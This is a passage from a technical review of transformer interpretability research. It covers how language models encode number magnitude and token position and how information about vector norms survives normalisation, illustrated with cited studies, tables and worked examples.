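Animals' estimates also show scalar variability, meaning that their spread grows in proportion to the number. An animal whose estimates of 10 are typically off by 1.5 would be off by about 15 at 100. In an April follow-up, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether the spread of activation vectors also grows this way.

The study reused the 26 numbers and five sentences with Llama 3 8B Instruct, its base version and Mistral 7B Instruct. For each number, Cacioli measured how far the five vectors lay from their average, before RMSNorm, and fitted the spread as a power of the number. Scalar variability would give an exponent of 1. The exponent was negative in all 16 layers studied in each model, so larger numbers had a smaller spread. The table uses the average exponents to give the spread at 1,000 as a percentage of the spread at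 1. An exponent of 1 would give 100,000%.

| Model | Complete vector | After removing each sentence's average | Along the main number axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 73% | 94% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 75% | 95% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B base | 81% | 97% | 56% |

The target exponent of 1 would suit an evenly spaced number line. On a logarithmic axis, a constant spread means a constant percentage error, so animal-like noise would have an exponent of 0. By that standard, the results for the complete vector are much closer to scalar variability than the paper's title suggests. Along the main number axis, however, the spread still shrinks as numbers grow. If positions there are exactly logarithmic, the percentage error at 1,000 is only about a quarter of that at 1 in the two instruction-tuned models. This figure is calculated from the exponents; Cacioli did not measure it.

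The spread also has a different origin. An animal's estimates vary even when it sees the same thing twice, but a transformer computes essentially the same vector every time it reads the same sentence. Cacioli measured the effect of context, and only roughly, with five sentences per number. The spread correlated strongly with how often each number occurs in text (about 0.84), perhaps because common numbers appear in more varied contexts. The result gives no evidence of a limited supply of noisy neurons, which many theories use to explain scalar variability in animals. The models share the compressed spacing of an animal number sense, but the result gives little reason to think they share its mechanism.

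### Steering along a direction

Zhu and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B uses a direction for size by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream along the direction their probe used for the answer to a sum. When they did this in layers 14 to 19, the model gave a larger answer in 73% of cases. They counted any larger answer as a success, so the test shows that the direction affects the size of the answer, but not that it controls the exact value.

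Another of their experiments shows that addition depends on the separate digits of the inputs. In 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activation at the 7 with the activation from the same position in 9999. The answer changed from 6912 to 6932, as if the first number were now 5698. A probe at that position can read the value of the number so far, 567, but the swap changed only the tens digit. This agrees with the evidence for digit-wise codes in the previous section.

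Some directions also track the size of numbers that the text does not state. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and used partial least squares to predict the model's answer from its activations at the name. Seven components predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91. For most of the six properties tested, two or three components were enough to reach 80% of the best fit.

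Heinzerling and Inui then pushed the activations along single directions from this analysis. Larger pushes along the main birth-year direction changed the model's answer for Popper's birth year from 1902 to 1929, 1932 and 1941. Pushes the other way gave 1887 and 1882, then jumped to 1619 and later returned to 1888. The direction therefore mostly preserves order, but equal pushes do not produce equal changes. Answers about population also jumped, and one small push changed the answer for the German town of Zittau from 40,000 to 10 million. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that tokenisation and very common numbers may cause the jumps.

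A good probe fit did not predict good control over the model's answer. Elevation had by far the worst fit, with an R² of 0.43, yet the rank correlation between the size of the push along the probe's direction and the answer was 0.88. For population, R² was at least 0.79, but the correlation was only 0.65.

The directions also affected properties other than the intended one. Pushing along the birth-year direction, for example, changed the model's answers about years of death, with a correlation of 0.68. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for others. Some overlap is natural, since people born later tend to die later, but the models may also have a general direction for "larger" that they convert into years or metres, depending on the question.

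### Comparing two numbers

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked whether models use such directions to compare facts, as in "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, five components predicted birth years from the activations at the names with an R² above 0.8. Pushing the second name's activation along the first component changed more answers than pushing it in a random direction. The effect disappeared in roughly the second half of the layers. It was weaker for latitude, where Llama answered only 56% of comparisons correctly before any push. El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every changed answer, whether or not the push should have caused that change, so this is weaker evidence than a test that predicts each new answer.

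Models can also hold information about size without using it. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models got 50% to 70% right, while linear classifiers applied to the same models' activations got 94% to 99% right. Training on the task raised the models' average accuracy to 91.6%. When the training also rewarded activations from which a classifier could extract the right answer, the average rose to 94.8%, although one model did slightly worse.

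*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, by Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), contains the most detailed causal account so far. They studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completes "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". Its activations for numbers lie on a curve, but copying only the coefficient along a single direction usually changed the comparison.

Suppose the model is choosing the larger of 12 and 61, and the researchers replace the first number's coefficient along this direction in layer 13 with the one for 99. The model then answers 12. It treats the first number as the larger one, but gets the digits of its answer from somewhere other than this direction. With two-digit numbers, the answer switched to the smaller number in 94% of held-out cases, judged by its first digit. With three-digit numbers, the rates were 86% and 80% for two separately fitted directions.

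The comparison takes two more layers. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the second number's token, where it lies along a direction almost perpendicular to the one for the second number's size, so the two directions span a plane. Some neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers over limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine the results into a signal for which number is larger. When Hindupur and colleagues moved the activation around this plane, the model's answer changed as this account predicts. Freezing 12 of these neurons greatly weakened the effect of changing the sizes.

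Hindupur and colleagues fitted some of the directions by searching for ones that changed the answer. Such a search can find shortcuts that the model does not normally use, although the match with specific attention heads and neurons makes this less likely. They also note that they showed these directions are sufficient to change the answer, but did not show that the model needs them to produce it.

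To find the larger of two numbers, a model only needs the sign of their difference. But Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts and line widths along curves to compare them, perhaps because its attention heads must detect when the two are a certain distance apart.

In Cacioli's first study, pushing along the size direction in Llama had 4.1 times the effect of random pushes in layer 5, but only 1.2 times in layer 23, where the logarithmic geometry was clearest. This may be because Llama, like Qwen, compares the numbers early. If it has already compared them by layer 23, changing their sizes there would have little effect on the result. The contrast was much smaller in Mistral, 2.9 against 2.3. With 4,096 dimensions and only 26 numbers, many other directions would also have fitted equally well.

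### Reading a direction after normalisation

A linear read-out of size after RMSNorm is reliable only if the vector's norm before normalisation stays steady across contexts. Suppose a model stores the base-2 logarithm of a number, so that 1,000 has a coefficient of about 10. If another sentence makes the vector's norm 10% smaller, the normalised coefficient is read as about 11.1, which corresponds to about 2,150. An evenly spaced code would give 1,111. The logarithmic code is more sensitive because adding to the coefficient multiplies the number it represents. The error would be smaller near whichever number has a coefficient of zero.

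Normalisation affects comparing two numbers less than reading an exact value. If both sizes are in the same vector, as in Qwen, RMSNorm divides them by the same norm, so the sign of their difference stays the same. The success of one-dimensional interventions on comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a sublayer could read an exact value from the same direction.

Normalisation itself could also compress the spacing between numbers by moving evenly spaced numbers onto an arc. The steps between large numbers shrink on both an arc and a logarithmic scale, but in different patterns. The table gives the share of the path from 1 to 10,000 that each step covers, for an arc whose reference component is 100 times as long as one unit of the number.

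| Step | Share on the arc | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.6% | 7.5% |
| 9 to 10 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 1 to 10 | 5.8% | 25% |
| 10 to 100 | 44.2% | 25% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 44.2% | 25% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 5.8% | 25% |

If numbers are evenly spaced before normalisation and lie on an arc after it, small numbers should stay nearly evenly spaced and very large ones should be crowded together. A logarithmic code is already compressed before normalisation, and each tenfold increase covers the same distance.

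None of the studies above tested this comparison, which is this report's own analysis. Cacioli fitted linear, logarithmic and power-law curves but did not fit an arc. The logarithmic pattern in distances measured before RMSNorm counts against a simple arc in those layers, although an earlier layer could have read a compressed value and written it back.

A model may also combine the two codes. The base-2 logarithm of ten billion is about 33, so if the reference component were 100 times as long as one unit of the logarithm, all numbers from 1 to ten billion would fit within the first 18 degrees of an arc, where a linear read-out works well. But with noise of 0.001 radians, the level assumed for arcs earlier, the recovered number would be off by about 7%.

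## Positions in a sequence: constant-norm embeddings and rotary encoding

The tokens that spell a number determine its size, but no token contains its own position in the text. Attention doesn't supply the position either. In the first layer, shuffling the earlier tokens changes neither their scores nor their weighted average, so the next token would get the same attention output after "dog bites man" as after "man bites dog". Designers therefore usually add position information. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding before the first block, while most current models rotate the queries and keys inside attention according to position.

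### The GPT-2 helix

GPT-2 has 1,024 learned position vectors, one for each place in its context window. Yedidia, in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three dimensions hold about 90% of the variance of these vectors in the smallest GPT-2, and that the vectors trace a helix in those dimensions. If position were encoded by a single coordinate running from 0 to 1,023, the vectors would lie on a straight line instead. Of nine GPT-2 models, some trained by OpenAI and some at Stanford, eight have a clear helix and the ninth, GPT-2 XL, has a faint one. Position 0 is always an outlier. In OpenAI's models, roughly the first 100 positions also stray from the helix and lie farther apart.

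Yedidia left the reason open. Commenters on the post suggested that normalisation would flatten a straight line, and that a helix lets a model look back a fixed number of tokens with one rotation and shift. Both ideas resemble the later explanations of the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The plots of the helix don't show the vectors' norms, because principal component analysis measures from the average vector rather than from zero. Gibson's (2025) *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* plots the norms for three sizes of GPT-2 and finds only moderate variation after about the first 100 positions. The position vectors are also nearly perpendicular to the token embeddings. The largest cosine was 0.15, for a glitch token (an anomalous vocabulary entry).

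### Why a constant norm protects the token

Let E be the embedding of a token, with norm e, and P the vector of its position, with norm p. If they are perpendicular, their sum has norm √(e² + p²), and normalisation turns it into

E/√(e² + p²) + P/√(e² + p²)

times the usual factor √d. The size of the token's part depends on p. If p is the same constant C at every position, the token's part is the same wherever the token occurs, and a linear map that detects the token works equally well throughout the text.

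The table shows the length of the token's part, before multiplication by √d, for a token of norm 4. It compares position vectors that all have norm 3 with position vectors whose norm grows by 0.03 per position.

| Position | Constant norm | Growing norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

With the growing norm, a detector for this token would respond six times as strongly at position 100 as at position 1,000. If the growing vectors all pointed the same way, they would form an arc encoding with the token as its reference component, so late positions would also crowd together.

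GPT-2 meets the two conditions only approximately, but the errors are small. With these norms, a position vector 10% longer than the others shrinks the token's part by 3.6%, and a cosine of 0.15 between the token and position vectors shrinks it by 6.5%.

This protection does not extend to the position's part, P/√(e² + C²), which still depends on the token's norm, e. Its length is 0.60 for a token of norm 4 and 0.45 for one of norm 6. Other content therefore interferes with a linear read-out of position just as it does with a read-out from an arc.

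GPT-2 learned position vectors with nearly constant norms. The original transformer's position vectors had exactly constant norms by design, because they consisted of sine and cosine pairs, like the circular codes for numbers.

Gibson argues that LayerNorm encourages models to keep these norms stable, and that the same applies to positions a model computes itself, such as the number of the current sentence or paragraph. If several such vectors are perpendicular and each has a constant norm, the total norm varies only with the content. The argument is plausible, but neither Gibson nor Yedidia trained a GPT-2 without LayerNorm for comparison. One of Yedidia's readers wondered whether a general penalty on large weights could have kept the vectors compact instead.

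### Rotating queries and keys

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query pair (q₁, q₂) at position m and a rate of θ per token, the result is

(q₁ cos mθ − q₂ sin mθ, q₁ sin mθ + q₂ cos mθ)

The squares of these two coordinates sum to q₁² + q₂², because the cross terms cancel, so the norm stays the same. If the query pair q starts at angle α and the key pair k at angle β, and the key is at position n, the rotations move them to α + mθ and β + nθ. Their dot product is then

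‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos(α − β + (m − n)θ)

The two positions appear only as the offset m − n.

At a rate of 30 degrees per token, a query (2, 0) at position 7 turns by 210 degrees and becomes (−1.73, −1), while a key (0, 1) at position 4 turns by 120 degrees and becomes (−0.87, −0.5). Their dot product is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, the maximum for vectors with these norms. At positions 107 and 104, they become (1.73, −1) and (0.87, −0.5), and the dot product is again 2. With the query at position 7, the same key at positions 5, 6 and 7 scores 1.73, 1 and 0, so among these positions, this pair of coordinates gives the highest score to the token three places back.

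The score in this example rises with distance before it falls. Su and colleagues say that one of RoPE's valuable properties is that the dependency between tokens decays with distance. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this decay need not occur. For any query and any distance, there is a key whose score peaks at that distance, and for random queries and keys the expected score is zero at every distance.

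A pair that turns 30 degrees per token repeats every 12 tokens, so the query above matches a key 15 places back just as well as one 3 places back. RoPE resolves this ambiguity by combining several periods, as circular codes for numbers do. In the standard setting, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian, so a full turn takes between about 6 and 60,000 tokens. Llama 3 lowers the slowest rate to about 1/500,000 of a radian per token.

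After a block normalises its input, it computes queries, keys and values from the result, and RoPE rotates only the queries and keys. The head's output is a weighted average of unrotated values, so position affects which tokens contribute to the residual stream, but RoPE never adds a position vector to it. Normalising the stream therefore can't change the rotation angles. The norms of the queries and keys still scale the attention scores, unless the model normalises those too.

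### Fast and slow rotations in trained models

A pair of coordinates can contribute at most the product of its query norm and key norm to an attention score. Barbero and colleagues used these norms to estimate how much Gemma 7B relies on each of the 128 rotation rates in its heads. The slowest pairs had by far the largest norms in every layer. The value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern, so the rotation probably causes it.

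A few heads rely on the fastest pairs instead. In the first layer, one of them attends almost entirely to the current token and another to the previous one, whatever the tokens are. Barbero and colleagues construct such heads in a way that closely resembles what they found in Gemma. If all queries and keys are the same vector, the score is highest at offset 0, and rotating the query back by one step moves the peak to the previous token. Longer queries and keys make the peak as sharp as desired. A single head without positional encoding can't do this, because copies of a repeated token can have identical keys and therefore receive identical scores.

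The slow pairs barely turn between nearby tokens, and Barbero and colleagues suspect that Gemma uses them to match tokens by meaning. To test this, they trained models with 2 billion parameters and left some of the pairs unrotated. The table gives the perplexity on two datasets. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Pairs that RoPE rotates | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
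| All but the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Only the fastest quarter | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Leaving the slowest quarter unrotated did no harm, as predicted, but it improved results by only about 0.5% on one dataset and practically nothing on the other. On Wiki, leaving out the fastest quarter also helped very slightly. The clearest result is that the fastest quarter provides much of the benefit by itself.

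*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) objects that a pair with low sensitivity to position can still carry positional information. A slow pair changes the score gradually with distance, so it covers a wide range at a coarse resolution. For example, a pair that turns by 1/1,000 of a radian per token loses only 0.005% of its peak score over 10 tokens but 46% over 1,000. It can distinguish the current paragraph from one several pages back, but not the tenth token from the eleventh. The norms in Gemma fit either view, since they limit how much a pair can contribute but don't show what it contributes. *RoSA* (2025), a fine-tuning method, also reports that the slow components often have stronger and denser activations, and describes them as crucial for long-range dependencies.

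Some models rotate only part of each query and key to encode position, leaving the remaining coordinates to match content regardless of position, as *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) rotates half the coordinates and narrows the range of rotation rates at both ends. The slowest pair of coordinates makes two full turns over the training length, and the fastest makes one turn every 32 tokens. In its experiments, removing more of the fastest rates gradually improved performance, then sharply reduced it.

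Slower pairs can also pick out a neighbouring token if the query and key vectors are long enough, so this need not conflict with Gemma's use of the fastest pairs. One step at the standard fastest rate lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.54, while one step at a rate of one turn per 32 tokens lowers it only to 0.98. To produce the same difference in score at the slower rate, the queries and keys would each have to be about five times as long.

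The exact rates may not matter much. *LeRoPE* (2026) lets the model learn them, with one extra parameter per rate. This outperformed fixed rates at every size from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, but ordinary RoPE needed only 3.4% more compute to match it at the largest size.

### How position gets into the residual stream

A head that attends to the previous token copies information about that token into the stream. This records the order of the two tokens but not the position of either. The stream may or may not also contain something like "this is token 300".

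RoPE alone can't put absolute position into the residual stream. If a text consists of one repeated token, all value vectors in the first layer are identical, so their weighted average is the same at every position, however the rotations change the attention weights. The same is true of every later layer. In a model with RoPE or no positional encoding, absolute position can enter the stream only if tokens differ.

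It also needs causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If the first token is a special marker, a head can then use the boundary-token method to encode the position on an arc, counting all tokens instead of only spaces.

Language models with causal attention can perform almost as well without explicit position encoding as with it. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) reports that models with 1.3 billion parameters had a perplexity of 13.10 without an encoding and 13.05 with learned position vectors. In models without causal attention, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides, the perplexity was 147 without an encoding and about 4 with one. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that causal attention lets a model estimate how many tokens precede the current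 one.

Small nonlinear probes were trained to predict token positions from 0 to 1,023. In the model without positional encoding, the probes did no better than chance at the start of the network but succeeded within four layers. By the middle layers, they were about as accurate as in the model with learned position vectors, though their accuracy was lower for later tokens. Shuffling the preceding tokens raised the model's loss from about 4 to about 11, which shows that the model depends on word order but not that it uses absolute position. The probes also read the layers' outputs directly, so they may have relied on vector norm.

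Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, propose norm as the source of positional information. They analysed an untrained model whose inputs are independent random vectors. Attention is nearly uniform in this model, so the attention output at position m is roughly an average of m independent vectors. The variance of such an average is proportional to 1/m, so the output gets shorter at later positions. With their settings, each input coordinate has a variance of 0.0004, and the attention output adds 0.094/m to it. The norm of the stream vector therefore falls about 13-fold between positions 1 and 512.

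Normalisation removes this difference in norm, but the direction also changes with position, because the input keeps its size while the attention output shrinks. By the figures above, the angle between the stream vector and the token's own input is 86 degrees at position 1, 57 degrees at position 100 and 34 degrees at position 512. The input serves as a reference component, but it differs from token to token, so no fixed linear map can measure the angle. Chi and colleagues identify a statistical pattern that a classifier could use instead. The particular weights give some coordinates more than their share of the attention output, and the typical size of these coordinates after LayerNorm falls with position.

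Real text repeats words, and training changes the weights. Chi and colleagues still found the shrinking variance in the lowest layer of a trained model, but higher layers deviated from this pattern.

In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) look for position in the direction of vectors instead. Under causal attention, nearby tokens average over nearly the same earlier tokens, so their outputs should point in similar directions. In the simplest case, with uniform attention over independent vectors of equal norm, the cosine between the outputs at positions i and j is √(i/j) for i smaller than j. This gives 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, 0.71 for 10 and 20, and 0.95 again for 100 and 110, because the cosine depends only on the ratio of the positions, as on a logarithmic scale.

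Zuo and colleagues trained small models without positional encoding on tasks such as reversing a string of digits. They measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens had the higher cosine similarity to a given token. The share was 76% to 99% across all tasks and layers, compared with 50% by chance, while the token embeddings were near chance. The norms followed token order before training but often not afterwards, and on the reversal task their order was reversed in the last layer. Direction therefore seems to encode position better than norm does in these models, and normalisation preserves it. However, the similarity pattern is also present before training, so it doesn't show that the models use it. The inputs were also only about 20 tokens long.

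Similarity also gives only relative information within one text, so position 50 need not have the same vector in every text. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, looked for vectors shared across texts by averaging the activations at each position over 32,000 texts. They compared versions of the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama that they had trained further with RoPE or without any positional encoding. In both, only about the first four positions had distinct averages after the first layer, but all positions did by the seventh. The first-layer pattern also appeared in the larger models Llama 3 8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B.

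Dong and colleagues show that attention can produce these averages if it prefers certain tokens. With uniform attention, the average over many texts would be the same at every position. The first token can attend only to itself, but later tokens can attend to a growing set, and a set of ten usually contains a more strongly preferred token than a set of two. In their simulation, the average output rose quickly over the first positions and then levelled off, with and without RoPE.

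To find out where later tokens get their position, they removed these averages from the values of chosen tokens. Removing them at the first four positions raised perplexity from 7.56 to over 1,000 in the model with no positional encoding, and from 6.06 to 12.28 in the RoPE model. Removing them at positions 4 to 256 had much less effect, raising perplexity to 13.36 and 6.24 respectively. The first tokens seem to anchor the positions of the rest, and the model without positional encoding depends on them far more than the RoPE model does.

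In the RoPE model, removing only what distinguishes each of the first four positions from the overall average raised perplexity to over 1,000. Deleting the values of those tokens altogether removes more, but raised perplexity only to 11.98. A possible explanation is that attention heads, which often put much of their weight on the first tokens, copied the remaining average into every later token. The jump to over 1,000 is therefore poor evidence that the RoPE model needs absolute position.

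An intervention on a model without positional encoding is more convincing. Dong and colleagues trained the model on texts of 2,048 tokens. When they tested it on 8,192-token texts from a collection of books, its perplexity was 1,078.5. They then replaced the position averages in one layer with a stretched version, so that the longer texts used only vectors from the range seen in training. Perplexity fell to 44.2, compared with 29.0 for the unmodified model at its training length. The model must be using these vectors, or something that depends on them. Because the replacement changed both their norms and their directions, the experiment doesn't show which matters.

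## How information about vector norm gets past normalisation

The position experiments do not show whether a model uses the norms of its vectors or only their directions. No sublayer in a pre-normalised transformer can read the norm of the residual stream directly, but information about the norm can reach later layers in several ways. Researchers have measured some of these effects in trained models, but it is much less clear whether models use them to represent quantities.

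### Dilution in a growing stream

Suppose a sublayer receives a normalised stream vector and adds an update of norm 5 at right angles to the stream. The update is the same whether the stream vector has norm 10 or 100, because normalisation gives the sublayer the same input. But it turns the vector by 27 degrees in the first case and only 3 degrees in the second. The next normalisation preserves this difference, so later layers receive a direction that depends on the norm before the update.

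Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that the sublayer cannot adjust the size of its updates to each token's vector norm. Training can fit the updates to the average norm, but they will be too small for tokens with unusually long vectors and too large for tokens with short ones.

Adding vectors to the residual stream usually increases its norm. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that if the updates are independent and each has norm 1, the norm after L layers is about √L. Growth would then slow to about 1% per layer by layer 48. But measurements from 2023 show that the norm in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, grows steadily by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41. At that rate, a component that no later layer renews or removes loses half its share of the stream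 in 16 layers. Over 48 layers, the norm would grow by a factor of 1.045⁴⁸, or about 8.3, and the component's share would fall to roughly an eighth of the original.

For the norm to grow by a steady percentage, later layers must write larger updates, and in GPT-2 XL the increase in update size comes at least partly from the weights. When the feed-forward sublayers received random vectors of fixed norm, their outputs in layers 30 to 43 grew at the same rate as in normal use. One conjecture is that the norm grows because outweighing old information is easier than erasing it. To erase a component of 4, a sublayer has to write exactly −4, but its input contains only 4 divided by an unknown norm. Writing new components at a slightly larger scale avoids this problem.

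The pattern has exceptions. The norm grew faster than exponentially in GPT-2 Small and DistilGPT-2, and it fell in the last two layers of some models from the research group EleutherAI. The norm of the start-of-text token in GPT-2 XL also followed a different curve, growing enormously in the first layers. This token's vector hardly varies between texts because it can attend only to itself, so training could tune the weights to its exact norm and cancel components at that position.

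In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the stream in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. It again grew rapidly. The size of each layer's output relative to the stream was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. In much of the first half, the outputs pointed partly against the stream, which they interpret as erasing features. Erasing may therefore be more common than the conjecture about GPT-2 XL suggests.

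*SiameseNorm* (2026) also reports nearly exponential growth under pre-normalisation. Designers of newer models treat this growth as a problem. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the Kimi team calls each layer's shrinking share of the total "dilution", and replaces the plain sum of layer outputs with a weighted sum computed by attention.

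Keeping the norm small does not by itself prevent dilution. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the accumulated sum by the square root of the number of sublayers so far. This limits the norm, but it divides old and new outputs by the same number, so their shares are the same as in an ordinary sum. Figliolia and Millidge instead multiply each update by the current norm of the stream. In the example above, the update to the stream of norm 100 would have norm 50, and both streams would turn by 27 degrees. Their models outperformed standard transformers, especially at greater depth, and the standard models' streams reached norms up to 120 times as large. Their design also removes the part of each update that points along the stream, so these results do not show how much dilution alone harms performance.

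Growth that is the same for every token carries no information about any particular token, so the norm can encode a quantity only if it differs between tokens at the same depth. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that norms cluster around a typical value in seven models. In the model with the tightest cluster, the standard deviation was 2.5% of the mean. In the example, a stream 2.5% longer than average would turn by 26.0 degrees instead of 26.6, so a later layer would need a precise read-out to detect the difference. None of these studies tested whether models use such differences.

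### Large coordinates as rulers

A stable coordinate that is much larger than all the others can preserve information about their size through normalisation. Suppose it always equals 100, and the other coordinates together have norm 3 in one vector and 6 in another. Dividing each vector by its norm leaves the other coordinates with norms of 0.030 and 0.060, so the second is still twice the first. The large coordinate serves as a fixed reference, like a long reference component in an arc encoding. If the large coordinate varies, it changes the normalised size of the others even when they stay the same. With the others fixed at norm 3, raising it from 10 to 100 cuts their norm after the division from 0.29 to 0.03.

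A well-known case is StyleGAN, an image-generating network whose images often contained blobs resembling water droplets. The blobs also appeared in the network's feature maps (grids of activations), even when they were not obvious in the finished image. StyleGAN normalised each feature map separately, which removed differences in strength between the maps. Its developers, Karras and colleagues, suggested in 2020 that the network produced a local spike strong enough to dominate a map's statistics, and that the spike's height then set the signal strength in the rest of the map. When they removed the normalisation step, the droplets disappeared completely.

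The droplets' disappearance shows that they depended on normalisation. It fits the idea that they controlled signal strength, but does not test it directly. As further support for this idea, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that Karras and colleagues could reproduce the scaling effect without normalisation by letting the input adjust the network's weights.

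A similar conjecture is that some versions of GPT-2 use a direction with a very large component in the residual stream to preserve information about scale through LayerNorm. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that the most extreme coordinates in language models, called massive activations, exceed typical values by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 and can stay nearly constant across inputs.

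However, massive activations occur mainly at a single token, usually the first (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*). LayerNorm processes each token separately, so a huge coordinate at the first token cannot serve as a reference for any other token's norm. Its known effect is to help make the first token an attention sink, where heads can put attention weight that is not needed elsewhere. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations in Qwen3-4B to one layer, whose unusually large gains and feed-forward weights amplify the first token.

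Even at the sink token, one coordinate need not determine the norm. When McClendon and colleagues removed the largest coordinate in a model with 51 million parameters, the token's norm changed by only about 5%. Normalisation also does not cancel the norm's effect on training. The gradient, which determines how the weights change, is divided by the vector's norm as it passes backwards through the normalisation layer. When the researchers removed different large coordinates, the product of norm and gradient stayed roughly constant. A large norm may therefore protect a heavily attended token from excessive gradients, which would explain massive activations without treating them as a ruler.

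Other outliers are better candidates. Qiu and colleagues found what they call residual sinks, coordinates that are large for most tokens, in Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. To find out what large activations do, they trained versions of a 2-billion-parameter model, some with gated attention, which can shrink a head's output directly and makes massive activations largely unnecessary.

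| Version | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Fixed function of each coordinate instead of normalisation layers | 73 | 2.216 |
| Activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations capped at 100 | – | training failed |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, activations capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, learned multipliers before RMSNorm | 640 | 1.954 |
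| Gated attention, learned gate after RMSNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Without normalisation layers, large activations almost vanished, as the droplets did in StyleGAN. But that version also trained much worse and needed a lower learning rate, so the missing normalisation may not be the only cause. The last two rows are more informative because both changes reduced the outliers without harming the model. Multipliers before RMSNorm can enlarge a coordinate just for the division, so it need not be large in the residual stream. A gate after RMSNorm can shrink the other coordinates directly. The reduction in both cases is as expected if the outliers serve to rescale the other coordinates.

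The gains support this. In a larger model, the outlier coordinate had a gain as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1. The coordinate therefore strongly influences the division, and the gain then almost removes it.

These results are good evidence that outliers rescale other coordinates and that training benefits from this. Qiu and colleagues say they did not investigate why the rescaling is necessary. They also did not test whether a model reads the size of anything by comparing it with an outlier. The conjecture about GPT-2 is plausible but unconfirmed.

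### Neurons that adjust confidence

The clearest evidence that a model exploits normalisation comes from the last step before its prediction. A final normalisation layer rescales the residual stream, the unembedding matrix turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by a factor between 0 and 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing which token is most likely.

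*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons that do this. They are called entropy neurons because entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. They write to directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, known as its effective null space.

A small example is a stream with three coordinates and a vocabulary of two tokens. Token A's score is twice the first normalised coordinate, and token B's is twice the second. The third coordinate affects neither score, so it spans the null space. The table shows what happens when a neuron adds to the third coordinate.

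| Stream vector | After RMSNorm | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | (1.73, 0, 0) | 3.46 | 0 | 97% |
| (3, 0, 4) | (1.04, 0, 1.39) | 2.08 | 0 | 89% |
| (3, 0, 12) | (0.42, 0, 1.68) | 0.84 | 0 | 70% |

The neuron never changes the first coordinate, but it makes the vector longer, so RMSNorm divides by a larger number. A larger norm alone would not be enough, since (30, 0, 0) is ten times as long as (3, 0, 0) but gives the same probabilities. The third coordinate acts as another dimmer because it also changes the vector's direction.

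Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen directions in GPT-2 Small with almost no effect on the scores. There is no obvious reason for the unembedding matrix to produce such directions, since the model has only 768 coordinates and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions and have unusually large output weights. Training penalises large weights, which suggests that these neurons do something useful.

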